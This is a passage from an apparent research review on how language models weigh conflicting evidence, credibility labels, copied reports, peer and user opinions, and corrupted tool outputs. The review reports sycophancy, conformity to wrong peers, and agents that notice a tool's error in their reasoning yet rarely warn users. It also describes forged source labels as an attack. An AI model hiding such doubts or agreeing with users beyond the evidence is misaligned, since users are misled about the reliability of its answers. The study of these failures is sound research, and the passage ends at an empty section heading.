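Real documents contain much more than a value and a publisher's name. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CONFACT, a dataset built from claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba left the French national team because of remarks by President Macron. A search returned pages on both sides, including one from the BBC and one from Mehr News Agency. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, flags Mehr as untrustworthy. The larger part of the dataset has 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages.

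Of these claims, 486 are false, so a system that called every claim false would be 79.5% accurate. Macro-F1 is more informative because it averages separate scores for true and false claims. Calling every claim false would earn a macro-F1 of about 44 out of 100. The table gives macro-F1 for two of the three models, with source information from Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Method | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
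|---|---|---|
| No source information, answer directly | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| No source information, majority vote of passages | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| No source information, reason first | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Remove documents from low-credibility sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add a credibility score when ranking passages | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe each source, answer directly | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Describe each source, reason first | 68.3 | 73.9 |

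Taking a majority vote did little better than calling everything false. Describing the sources added about 2 points when models answered directly. When they reasoned first, the descriptions added 2.4 points for Mistral and nothing for Llama. Llama's best score with any kind of source information was 69.3, compared with 68.5 for the best method without it, although Ge and colleagues describe the improvement as 10 points.

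Filtering by credibility made almost no difference, and using credibility in the ranking lowered the scores by about 3 points. Ge and colleagues suggest several reasons. A highly credible outlet may have published little that bears on the claim, so ranking it higher can displace more relevant passages. Filtering can remove evidence that the model needs for comparison. Reducing an outlet's description to one number also loses information that a model could use if it read the description alongside the text.

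People found the task hard too. Of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged, annotators rated 69.8% as trustworthy. In a test with 20 claims, four researchers were 49.5% accurate without background on the sources and 50.3% accurate with it.

### Swapping the labels

CONFACT shows whether source information improves accuracy, but not which parts of a model's response it changes. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* by changing only the trust labels on the evidence. Their models read a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a web domain and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN trust. The models then output a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient), their confidence and whether they needed to search further, although no second search took place.

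The researchers then swapped the HIGH and LOW labels without changing any text or domain name. The models always output their most probable next token, so only the labels could cause a difference. The test, called TrustSwap, covers 1,584 claims: 984 political and general claims checked against web evidence, 400 from CONFACT, and 200 scientific claims.

Su and colleagues adopt a standard under which the text alone should determine the verdict, and the labels should affect only confidence and requests for more searching. Lower trust in the sources should reduce confidence and increase requests for searching, and higher trust should do the opposite.

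The table shows results for the 984 claims, using a prompt that explained the labels without advising how to use them. Verdict changes are shown as a share of cases in which the model's confidence was at least 70% before or after the swap. The "trained" models had brief reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, proper formatting and citing the right evidence. Veri-R1 is an existing fact-checking model with 3 billion parameters.

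| Effect of the swap | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Veri-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 7.6% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Verdict switched between "supports" and "refutes" | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Confidence where trust was lowered (points) | −6.6 | −7.3 | −11.0 | −12.4 | −14.3 |
| Confidence where trust was raised (points) | +7.6 | +6.0 | +6.7 | +8.9 | +9.8 |
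| Search requests where trust was lowered (points) | +6.2 | +6.7 | +11.7 | +17.3 | +17.6 |
| Search requests where trust was raised (points) | −6.1 | −6.1 | −5.3 | −10.6 | −13.1 |

Across all three datasets and both prompts, confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. The one exception for each was Veri-R1 on a group of 10 claims. The models therefore treated the labels as signals of reliability. But the test checks only the direction of change. It does not specify how often HIGH and LOW sources are right, so a 7-point fall in confidence could be far too small or too large.

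The verdict changed in 3.8% to 22.6% of confident cases for the Qwen3 models, depending on the dataset and prompt, and in 15.8% to 50.0% for Veri-R1. Most changes were to or from "insufficient evidence". In one example, two figures from the US immigration agency's website supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. Lowering both labels from HIGH to LOW changed the trained 4B model's verdict from "supports" to "insufficient", reduced its confidence from 95% to between 30% and 50%, and prompted a request for more searching. In another, raising a Facebook post's label from LOW to HIGH changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", which was correct, with confidence at 95% both times.

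A second prompt told the models not to let the labels change the verdict, yet verdicts changed more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. The prompt also advised them to ask for more searching rather than commit to a verdict when only low-trust sources were available, and nearly all the increase came from extra "insufficient" verdicts. Because the two instructions conflicted, this is a poor test of whether a clear instruction would work.

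Reinforcement learning made the 8B model's verdicts more sensitive to source labels in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, although the reward included no term for trust. The training data probably contributed. Every training claim with a source labeled LOW was false, so a model could earn reward by treating that label as a sign of falsehood.

The proposed remedy, trust-swap augmentation, breaks that association. Each training claim appears twice, once with its original labels and once with HIGH and LOW swapped, and the correct verdict is the same both times. Nothing in the reward constrains confidence or search requests. In the 4B model, the augmentation lowered the rate of verdict changes from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test, and by a relative 7% to 35% in four of the six combinations. Accuracy and the responses of confidence and search stayed about the same. Verdict changes also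 fell, from 7.9% to 6.5%, when all labels were removed, a change the model had not trained on.

These small gains came from fewer changes to and from "insufficient". Switches between "supports" and "refutes" were as frequent as before. Of 29 claims whose verdicts changed in at least four of five training runs without the remedy, 23 still changed in every run with it. In the 8B model, the rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model's lower learning rate may have weakened the training, but they did not test this.

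### Should credibility count towards the verdict?

Ge and colleagues want a fact-checker to prioritize reliable sources when it decides whether a claim is true. By Su and colleagues' standard, a verdict that changes because of a label is a mistake, so the two groups would judge some of the same behaviour in opposite ways.

Under Bayes' rule, more credible sources should get more weight. Suppose HIGH sources are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and LOW sources 60%. A HIGH source says yes and a LOW source says no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the sources err independently, the odds of yes are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, or a probability of 86%. If the labels are swapped, the probability of yes falls to 14%, so the best answer changes from yes to no.

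Su and colleagues argue that tying the verdict to the text loses no information, because the model can express its doubts through confidence and search requests. But in the example, a system that kept answering yes while honestly reporting 14% confidence would give the less likely answer. Many users also seem to want credibility to affect a model's beliefs. Most of the 299 American users surveyed in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* agreed that a model should change its belief more when a source is more reliable, and said they would trust it less if it did not.

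One argument for the other standard is that source labels don't show whether a particular article is accurate. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) points out that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores outlets rather than the accuracy of individual articles. A good newspaper sometimes makes mistakes, and a poor one may report a football score correctly. Credibility also depends on the subject, so Drugs.com is a better source on medicines than on films. Ratings are not arbitrary, though. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings agree closely with other expert and public ratings of news sites.

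Errors in labels are a reason to give the labels less weight, but not necessarily to ignore them. If there were a one-in-five chance that the two labels in the example had been swapped, the probability of yes would still be 71%.

Forgery is a stronger objection to using the labels. An attacker who can edit them will do so only where this changes the verdict, so the labels' average accuracy doesn't measure the risk. Reaching the verdict without the labels prevents this attack, although an attacker could still plant false text. It also lets readers check the verdict against the documents without having to accept someone's rating of the publishers.

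The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. Su and colleagues ask what the evidence supports, and a label has little bearing on what a passage says. CONFACT tests whether the claim is true, and for that the passage's reliability clearly matters. If the documents all agree, a system could answer both questions by reporting what they say and how likely it is to be true. But if they conflict, the system needs some way to weigh them even to summarize what the evidence supports overall.

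Su and colleagues call their standard a design choice and also offer a weaker one, under which a system may answer "insufficient" when it has only low-trust sources. They argue that switches between "supports" and "refutes" are errors under either standard. Their reason is that 74% of these switches in the trained 4B model occurred where the evidence had HIGH sources but no LOW ones, so the swap lowered the labels of all the HIGH sources together. That argument works if every source had the same label, but the evidence could also include MEDIUM and UNKNOWN sources, whose labels did not change. If a HIGH source supports a claim and a MEDIUM source refutes it, the swap makes the MEDIUM source the more trusted of the two, and a Bayesian might well reverse the verdict.

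### Conflicts that credibility cannot settle

Documents often disagree for reasons other than unreliability. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked expert annotators to classify the search results for 458 queries. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases. In 115 the documents gave different but compatible answers, in another 115 they reported conflicting opinions or research findings, and in 62 some were out of date. Only 5 involved misinformation. The researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so these shares do not describe searches in general. Misinformation may be rare because search engines demote it.

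Each type of conflict between documents calls for a different response. If they disagree about how many countries recognize same-sex marriage, the model should use the most recent count, even if an older page comes from a more prestigious publisher. If they disagree about whether people are fundamentally good, it should summarize the main views. Labeling each document's credibility HIGH or LOW does not help much in either case.

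*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a response acknowledges disagreement among documents. It splits the response into individual claims and checks each against every document. One version of the score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A second version calculates the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, then averages this over all claims. Lower is better on both, because documents should contradict a suitably qualified claim less often.

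In the first version of 100 three-paragraph reports about contested topics, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.513. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered its score only to 0.502 and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The metric may be partly responsible. If a balanced report says that one source reports X and another reports Y, the method might extract X and Y as separate claims, each contradicted by a document.

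The score also treats all documents alike, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A true statement counts as contested if a single conspiracy website denies it. In their tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling four models about conflicts and letting them answer again raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points. But one model that had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum changed its answer after several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing it was illegal. Asking gpt-oss-20b to first assess the documents' trustworthiness raised its accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

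### Judging credibility without a label

In a label experiment, researchers tell the model how credible each document is and test how it uses that information. The experiment can't show whether the model would judge credibility well on its own, as most web searches require.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tests separately whether models can judge a source's reliability and whether they act on that judgment. Thirteen models, up to GPT-5, answered a numerical question and were then told that a real news site gave a different figure. As described earlier, the site's reliability had almost no effect on how much they changed their answers. In one condition, the models first rated the site's reliability. These ratings were partly accurate, correlating at 0.41 with a composite of expert ratings. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at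 only 0.089 with the expert ones. The models therefore misjudged the sites and also only partly acted on their own judgments. Larger and newer models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

Other comparisons find that models have partial knowledge of news outlets' credibility. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's ratings of outlets correlated with human experts' ratings at 0.54. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models, including GPT-4o mini, rated some outlets higher or lower than NewsGuard did, depending on the outlets' political orientation.

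Ratings of known outlets don't help a model judge a site it has never seen. *The Synthetic Web* tests agents on an artificial internet without credibility labels, so they must judge each site by its content, reputation and links to other sites. It leaves out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot tests had trouble distinguishing them from those of high or low credibility.

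## Other agents, users and repeated evidence

To combine sources correctly, a model must account for both how reliable each one is and whether their errors are independent. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to yes on a yes-or-no question, and a source that is right 70% of the time answers yes. The probability of yes should now be 70%. If a second source, equally reliable and independent of the first, also answers yes, the odds rise by another factor of 0.7/0.3 and the probability reaches about 84%. But if the second source copied the first, it would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so the probability should stay at 70%.

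Many real cases fall in between. Suppose the second report has an even chance of being a copy. If the answer is yes, the first source reports yes with probability 0.7, and the second then agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so both report yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If the answer is no, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. After two yes reports, the probability that the answer is yes is therefore 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%.

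### Double counting

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models can make this kind of allowance. In their task, a hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Each of two sources holds a view of the fact, which may be wrong, and issues three reports, which may misstate that view. Each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation δ between the errors of one source's reports varies from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The prompt gives the prior, the mechanism and all the probabilities, so each of the 2,976 cases has one correct answer.

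Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to low reasoning effort, came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. The other four models, which had reasoning switched off or no reasoning mode, did much worse. Three identical reports from one source should count as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them like 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B like 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B like 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, and its most common answer was the prior.

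The researchers then added an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and ignore its others. Developers often use such instructions to prevent double counting. The rule is correct when δ is 1, but it discards useful evidence at lower values. Suppose the prior is 50%, δ is 0, one source reports yes three times, and the other reports yes twice and no once. The correct probability is 92%. The rule gives 78% if the second source's first report was yes, and 50% if it was no.

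Claude Haiku 5.5 shows both effects. The errors below are average squared distances from the correct probability.

| δ | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error | Haiku's error with the instruction | Error of the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
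| 1 | 1 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0 |

Haiku mostly followed the rule, so its error with the instruction was about the same as the rule's. The instruction therefore reduced Haiku's error only where double counting had caused more error than the rule would. Opus and Sol followed the rule in every case and had almost no error without the instruction, so it could only increase their error, and at δ = 0 it added 0.044. Luna's error fell by 0.014 at δ = 0, although it rarely followed the rule, because the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior and towards the correct probability.

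A gentler note said that a copy adds nothing and that different reports from one source count for as much as the stated process implies. This note did almost no harm, but it helped Haiku much less where double counting was worst.

Shao and colleagues did not measure closed-book calibration. A model that always repeated the prior would be perfectly calibrated here, like the model that ignored its tool in the earlier example. A model that followed the rule exactly would also be perfectly calibrated, because the rule gives the correct probability for someone who has seen only two of the six reports.

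The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol also depended on having exact numbers. When the prompt left out most of the probabilities and described the dependence in words, Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the prompt no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

### Copies, rewordings and record boundaries

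Search results rarely show how they depend on one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false news reports about invented people and let them answer "true", "false" or "unsure" for each claim. Phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and 100% after three reports with different wording.

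A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story helped only some models. It made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. With the note, Gemini Flash's acceptance fell to 79% for three copies and 20% for ten, but the note had no effect when the reports were worded differently, even though they still came from one source.

The way a system divides text into records also changes how much weight a model gives that text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented four 40-word passages from one document either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. They measured the relative probability that a model gave to two fixed answers, one of which the passages supported. Splitting the record raised the supported answer's share by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B,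 Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) and two sets of questions. Merging four passages from separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

Expanding a single record from 40 to 160 words raised the share by 3 to 30 points, less than splitting did in seven of the eight combinations. The split version still had the advantage every time in a control that matched the number of record slots, the headers and the total length. Whoever decides how to cut retrieved pages into chunks therefore also influences how much each page counts, probably without meaning to.

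Kawada and Kellis tested what happens when two messages arrive one after the other. In tests with only one message suggesting an answer, they had found that models carry over only part of their existing log-odds when new evidence arrives. They predicted that models would discount the first message in the same way when a second arrived, and the results for nine models on arithmetic problems were in the predicted direction. If two independent messages would each raise an answer's log-odds by 2 on their own, together they should raise them by 4, but Kawada and Kellis estimate that the models would raise them by about 2.6 to 3.2. The later message also counted for more, whereas a Bayesian would give independent messages the same weight in either order.

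The models correctly discounted most of an exact repeat of a message. But they also discounted agreement between distinct messages, so they would give two independent sources too little weight. The contrast with the news reports may come from the task, since a model can check a sum but has no information about an invented person.

### Answers from other agents

In many systems, several models read one another's answers. Researchers call it conformity when a model drops its own answer for the group's. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how much conformity depends on there being a group. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six lines that all asserted another answer, and answered again.

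| Text between the two answers | Right answers lost when the text was wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the text was right |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same from six numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six named people in conversation | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

When asked only to double-check, the models lost 10.3% of their right answers. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated assertion, and attributing the assertion to numbered people slightly weakened the effect. In a smaller test with two of the models, increasing the number of named speakers from one to six raised the share of right answers overturned only from 51.3% to 62.7%, while a single unattributed line overturned 91.6%.

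The two columns of the table are nearly equal, so these models gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. Initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. The unattributed lines overturned more than half of even the answers given with over 99% confidence. After switching to a wrong answer, the models gave it an average probability of 0.92. As with the guard models, temperature scaling changed none of these answers.

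Larger models are better at resisting peers who are wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed to seven wrong peers 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models with up to 4 billion. The larger models conformed less with each peer that sided with them. The small models conformed slightly more with one such ally (29.2%), and conformed much less only when allies were close to a majority. If peers are equally reliable and independent, each ally should offset one opponent, so conformity should fall steadily, as it did in the larger models.

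*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers give wrong ones, and how often it accepts a correction. It concludes that existing remedies for conformity improve one while worsening the other.

The same two rates determine whether multi-agent debate helps. In a debate, several models answer, read one another's answers and revise. If a share p of answers are right at first, models keep a share R of those and correct a share U of the rest, accuracy afterwards is

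pR + (1 − p)U

If models start at 70% accuracy (p = 0.7), keep 90% of their right answers (R = 0.9) and fix 20% of their wrong ones (U = 0.2), their accuracy falls slightly, to 69%. Agreement reached this way is also weak evidence, because the agents have read one another's answers and may have shared mistakes from the start. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which large, accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

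### Telling good peers from bad ones

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, varied how often simulated peers had agreed with a model in earlier rounds of a quiz. Their benchmark, KAIROS, shows the model those rounds and then the peers' answers to a new question. When the peers gave the wrong answer that Qwen2.5-14B found most plausible, the model kept 67.5% of its right answers if the peers had disagreed with it in every earlier round, and 54.0% if they had always agreed with it. Its confidence stayed about the same across these histories.

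The model did use the history, but "trust" in KAIROS means past agreement with the model, not past accuracy. Agreement suggests accuracy only to the extent that the model itself was right. Interaction also lowers accuracy overall in the benchmark, partly because of its design. The peers follow a fixed scheme in which they support the model, oppose it with the right answer or oppose it with a wrong one, and each peer is right only about a third of the time. Following such peers less would usually have been wise, but the result is weak evidence about debates among competent models.

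*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) found that memory of past encounters with peers changed which peers agents consulted, but detected no improvement in their answers.

A peer can also state its confidence in an answer. If the peer is calibrated, its stated confidence matches how often its answers at that confidence level are correct, which is much more useful to know than its average accuracy. An overconfident peer will seem more reliable than it is. *UMAS* (2026), a method for estimating confidence in multi-agent systems, scores a peer's credibility by how much more confident the peer is than the agent that is revising its own answer. The paper describes this score as a heuristic, not a way of detecting truth.

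*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a calibrated model correctly weights another model's answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then read whether another language model had chosen the same one. It was also told that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had first rescaled Gemma's token probabilities to match its accuracy, giving an expected calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. They therefore had the two numbers Bayes' rule needs, Gemma's calibrated confidence and the other model's stated accuracy.

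If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 90%. These changes are equal in log-odds, but the models gave disagreement markedly more weight than agreement. They also favoured their own earlier answers. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first choice and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it, although seeing that choice gave it no new information about the correct answer.

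Gemma was told that the adviser had been trained on the same dataset, so there was some reason to expect shared mistakes, which would make agreement weaker evidence than the benchmark assumes. Shared mistakes would not explain why a visible first answer matters so much. The study shows that a model can be well calibrated in its initial answers and still update poorly, but neither it nor the other studies of peers described here compare better- and worse-calibrated models.

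### A user's opinion

Users are also sources of evidence, and they may be right. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user more than the evidence justifies, so measuring it requires some estimate of how reliable the user's opinion is. The way a user presents a claim also matters a good deal to whether models accept it. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, all nine models adopted a wrong value more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user presented it as their own belief.

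Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated the effect of a user's opinion from the effect of anyone's opinion. The models they tested estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. Each model gave a probability for an outcome X after seeing evidence E, again when the prompt added that a named third party believed X, and again when it added that the user believed X. The table gives average changes in log-odds.

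| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A change of 1.16 would move a probability from 50% to 76%, and a change of 0.07 would move it to 52%. The second column measures sycophancy if the user knows no more than the third party. That assumption seems fair for a stranger's moral dilemma, but less so for the user's own affairs.

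A second measure compares each model with its own probabilities, as the coherence test of Imran and colleagues did. The researchers asked for the model's prior for X and for the probability of the evidence if X is true and if it is false, then calculated the posterior that these imply. They measured how far the model's stated posterior was from this figure, with and without the user's opinion. The opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far towards X. When the model had moved too little, the opinion usually reduced the error, because the two mistakes partly cancelled. The calculation includes only E and gives the opinion no weight, so a model that reasonably learned something from the user would also appear to be in error.

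Atwell and colleagues note that a model can follow Bayes' rule without being calibrated, since the rule concerns how beliefs change, not whether the initial beliefs were right. When they calibrated only the models' priors against known outcomes, the error increased. For example, suppose a model states a prior of 80% and, after seeing evidence that doubles the odds, a posterior of 89%. This update follows Bayes' rule. If calibration then lowers the prior to 60%, the rule gives a posterior of 75%, but the model's stated posterior is still 89%.

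Multiplying the odds of the stated posterior by the same factor as the prior's reduced the error. In the example, this turns 89% into 75%. But the correction is the same for answers with and without the user's opinion, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The user's extra effect on Llama 3.2 3B was 0.62 before calibration and 0.61 after.

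## Agents whose tools return wrong results

In most of the experiments so far, someone else gave the model the doubtful evidence. An agent requests its own evidence and can follow up on it, so it has more chances to catch an error.

### A search engine, a sub-agent and a code executor

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three kinds of tool and altered what the tools returned. The models ranged from small open ones such as GPT-OSS-20B to Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

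The first tool was a live web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. Before an agent saw the results, another model rewrote them so that a fixed wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. The wrong answer was either plausible, unrelated to the question, or invented. For example, when the question was "Who is chancellor of Germany?", the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the unrelated answer was "11", which was the answer to a different question, and the invented answer was "Teslan Fengrave".

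The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that reads a document and reports back. The agent had to summarize three documents. It had only their titles, but it could send the sub-agent to read each one. In the plausible version, the sub-agent's report replaced one main claim with a false one. For example, a report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. In the other version, the report kept all the true claims and added a false one.

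The third tool ran Python code for 300 arithmetic problems, such as finding the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to 2 in the milder version and up to 101 in the severe one. In half the problems they also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer repeats the corrupted content. It is hard to interpret alone because repeating that content is sometimes sensible. If a model cannot name the winner of a recent election without searching, for example, the search result is its best evidence. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It measures how often the tool's error replaces a right answer that the model could have given.

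| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Override, plausible error | Override, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 6.6% (unrelated), 26.8% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.9% (false claim added) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 22.7% (severe) |

These are averages over the 14 models. In search, the override rate is only about 12 points below the adoption rate, so ignorance explains a fairly small part of the problem.

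The code executor's average covers two kinds of mildly wrong output. On problems the models could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of those with the right sign and 15.5% of those with the wrong sign. The override rate also differed by type of problem, at 13.0% for addition and 57.7% for logarithms. The correct answer to every logarithm problem was positive, but GPT-OSS-120B adopted every negative output, and these made up about half of the corrupted outputs.

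In search, models that were more accurate without the tool were somewhat less likely to adopt its wrong output. The correlation between accuracy alone and override rate across the 14 models is −0.60, compared with only −0.12 for the sub-agent and −0.13 for the code executor. For example, GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems alone but adopted mildly wrong output on 60.2% of the ones it could solve. Muse Glimmer 30B solved 93.0% alone and had an override rate of 4.7%. Yang and colleagues report no confidence figures, so we cannot tell from their data whether better-calibrated models resisted wrong output more.

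They also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions, using the plausible errors.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Adoption | Override (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% (24–50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% (14–55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% (26–54%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% (24–47%) |

These override rates are below the average of the original 14 models, but one of the 14, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an even lower rate of 21.3%. The samples are small, and a question counted as known here after a single correct attempt, so some of the "known" answers may have been lucky guesses. Newer models have since replaced all four.

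On harder tasks, the override rate was 21.4% for arithmetic word problems, 47.3% for questions that required combining several searches, and 91.9% for four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. The 91.9% figure is weak evidence of overreliance. The models answered only 40.3% of those questions correctly without a report, so many of their right answers were probably guesses. An agent that hasn't read a document should also usually believe a report from one that has.

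### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models the same corrupted content in other ways. In one condition the user supplied it, and in another it appeared in the prompt under the heading "Context", as in a simple RAG system.

| Content | Adoption, from a tool | Adoption, from the user | Adoption, as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
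| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Output of a calculation | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether a result came from a tool or from the user made little difference for search results and summaries, but a very large difference for calculations. Yang and colleagues point out that the conditions also differed in other ways, so the difference for calculations doesn't necessarily show that models trust anything a tool returns. In the tool condition, the prompt told the model to solve the problem with the tool, so the model could write a program and leave the arithmetic to the computer. A model that received a number from the user had no way to run code and probably did the calculation itself. This explanation is supported by the fact that accuracy was about 3 points lower when the user supplied the correct number than when the tool did. A model that simply copied the user's number would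 not have made those extra mistakes.

Trust may still explain some of the difference, since Kawada and Kellis found that merely attributing a wrong value to a calculator made models accept it more often. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a model by pasting wrong calculations into the prompt would learn almost nothing about how the model treats the same errors when its own code produces them.

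### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Agents often react to a corrupted result before they adopt it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, nearly every model called the code executor more often when its output was wrong. The researchers also examined the final reasoning of six models in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible error and given the user a wrong answer. Two of these models, both Qwen, expose their full reasoning. With the code executor, Qwen3-235B noted some conflict or problem in 96.0% of these runs and mentioned the correct value in 64.2%. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%.

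The first figure in each pair is somewhat inflated because it includes remarks about rounding or formatting. The correct value appeared much less often in search, with mentions in 28.5% of Qwen3-235B's adopting runs and 17.6% of Qwen3-30B's. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano mentioned the correct value in under 1% of code runs, but their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave it out.

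Users rarely learned of these doubts. Across search and code, 4.2% of the answers that repeated corrupted content included a warning about the tool. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, wrote two thirds of the warnings, and without it the share falls to 1.5%.

Linear classifiers, or probes, could detect the corruption from the models' internal activations. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for each of three models to tell correct outputs from corrupted ones, using activations recorded just after the code executor's first output. They included only runs in which the model went on to accept that output. On problems not used in training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B, where 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information that separated correct outputs from corrupted ones, even though the models accepted both. The models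 may not have been able to use this information without help, because the probes learned from labeled examples of one kind of corruption in one kind of task. Attempts to use it, and the other remedies in the study, had modest or inconsistent effects.

Agents also carry on with a task after receiving evidence that they should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that an agent should complete and one that it should decline or question. In one example, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives its version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

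Averaged over 17 models, agents succeeded on 56% of pairs in which a necessary tool failed but only 28% of pairs in which the evidence conflicted. The best scores were 76.1% for GPT-5.5 on tool failures and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on conflicting evidence. When agents should have stopped for a problem that emerged during the task but continued, they had already seen the problem in a tool result 74% of the time. Models that completed one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other.

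### When a tool is worse than no tool

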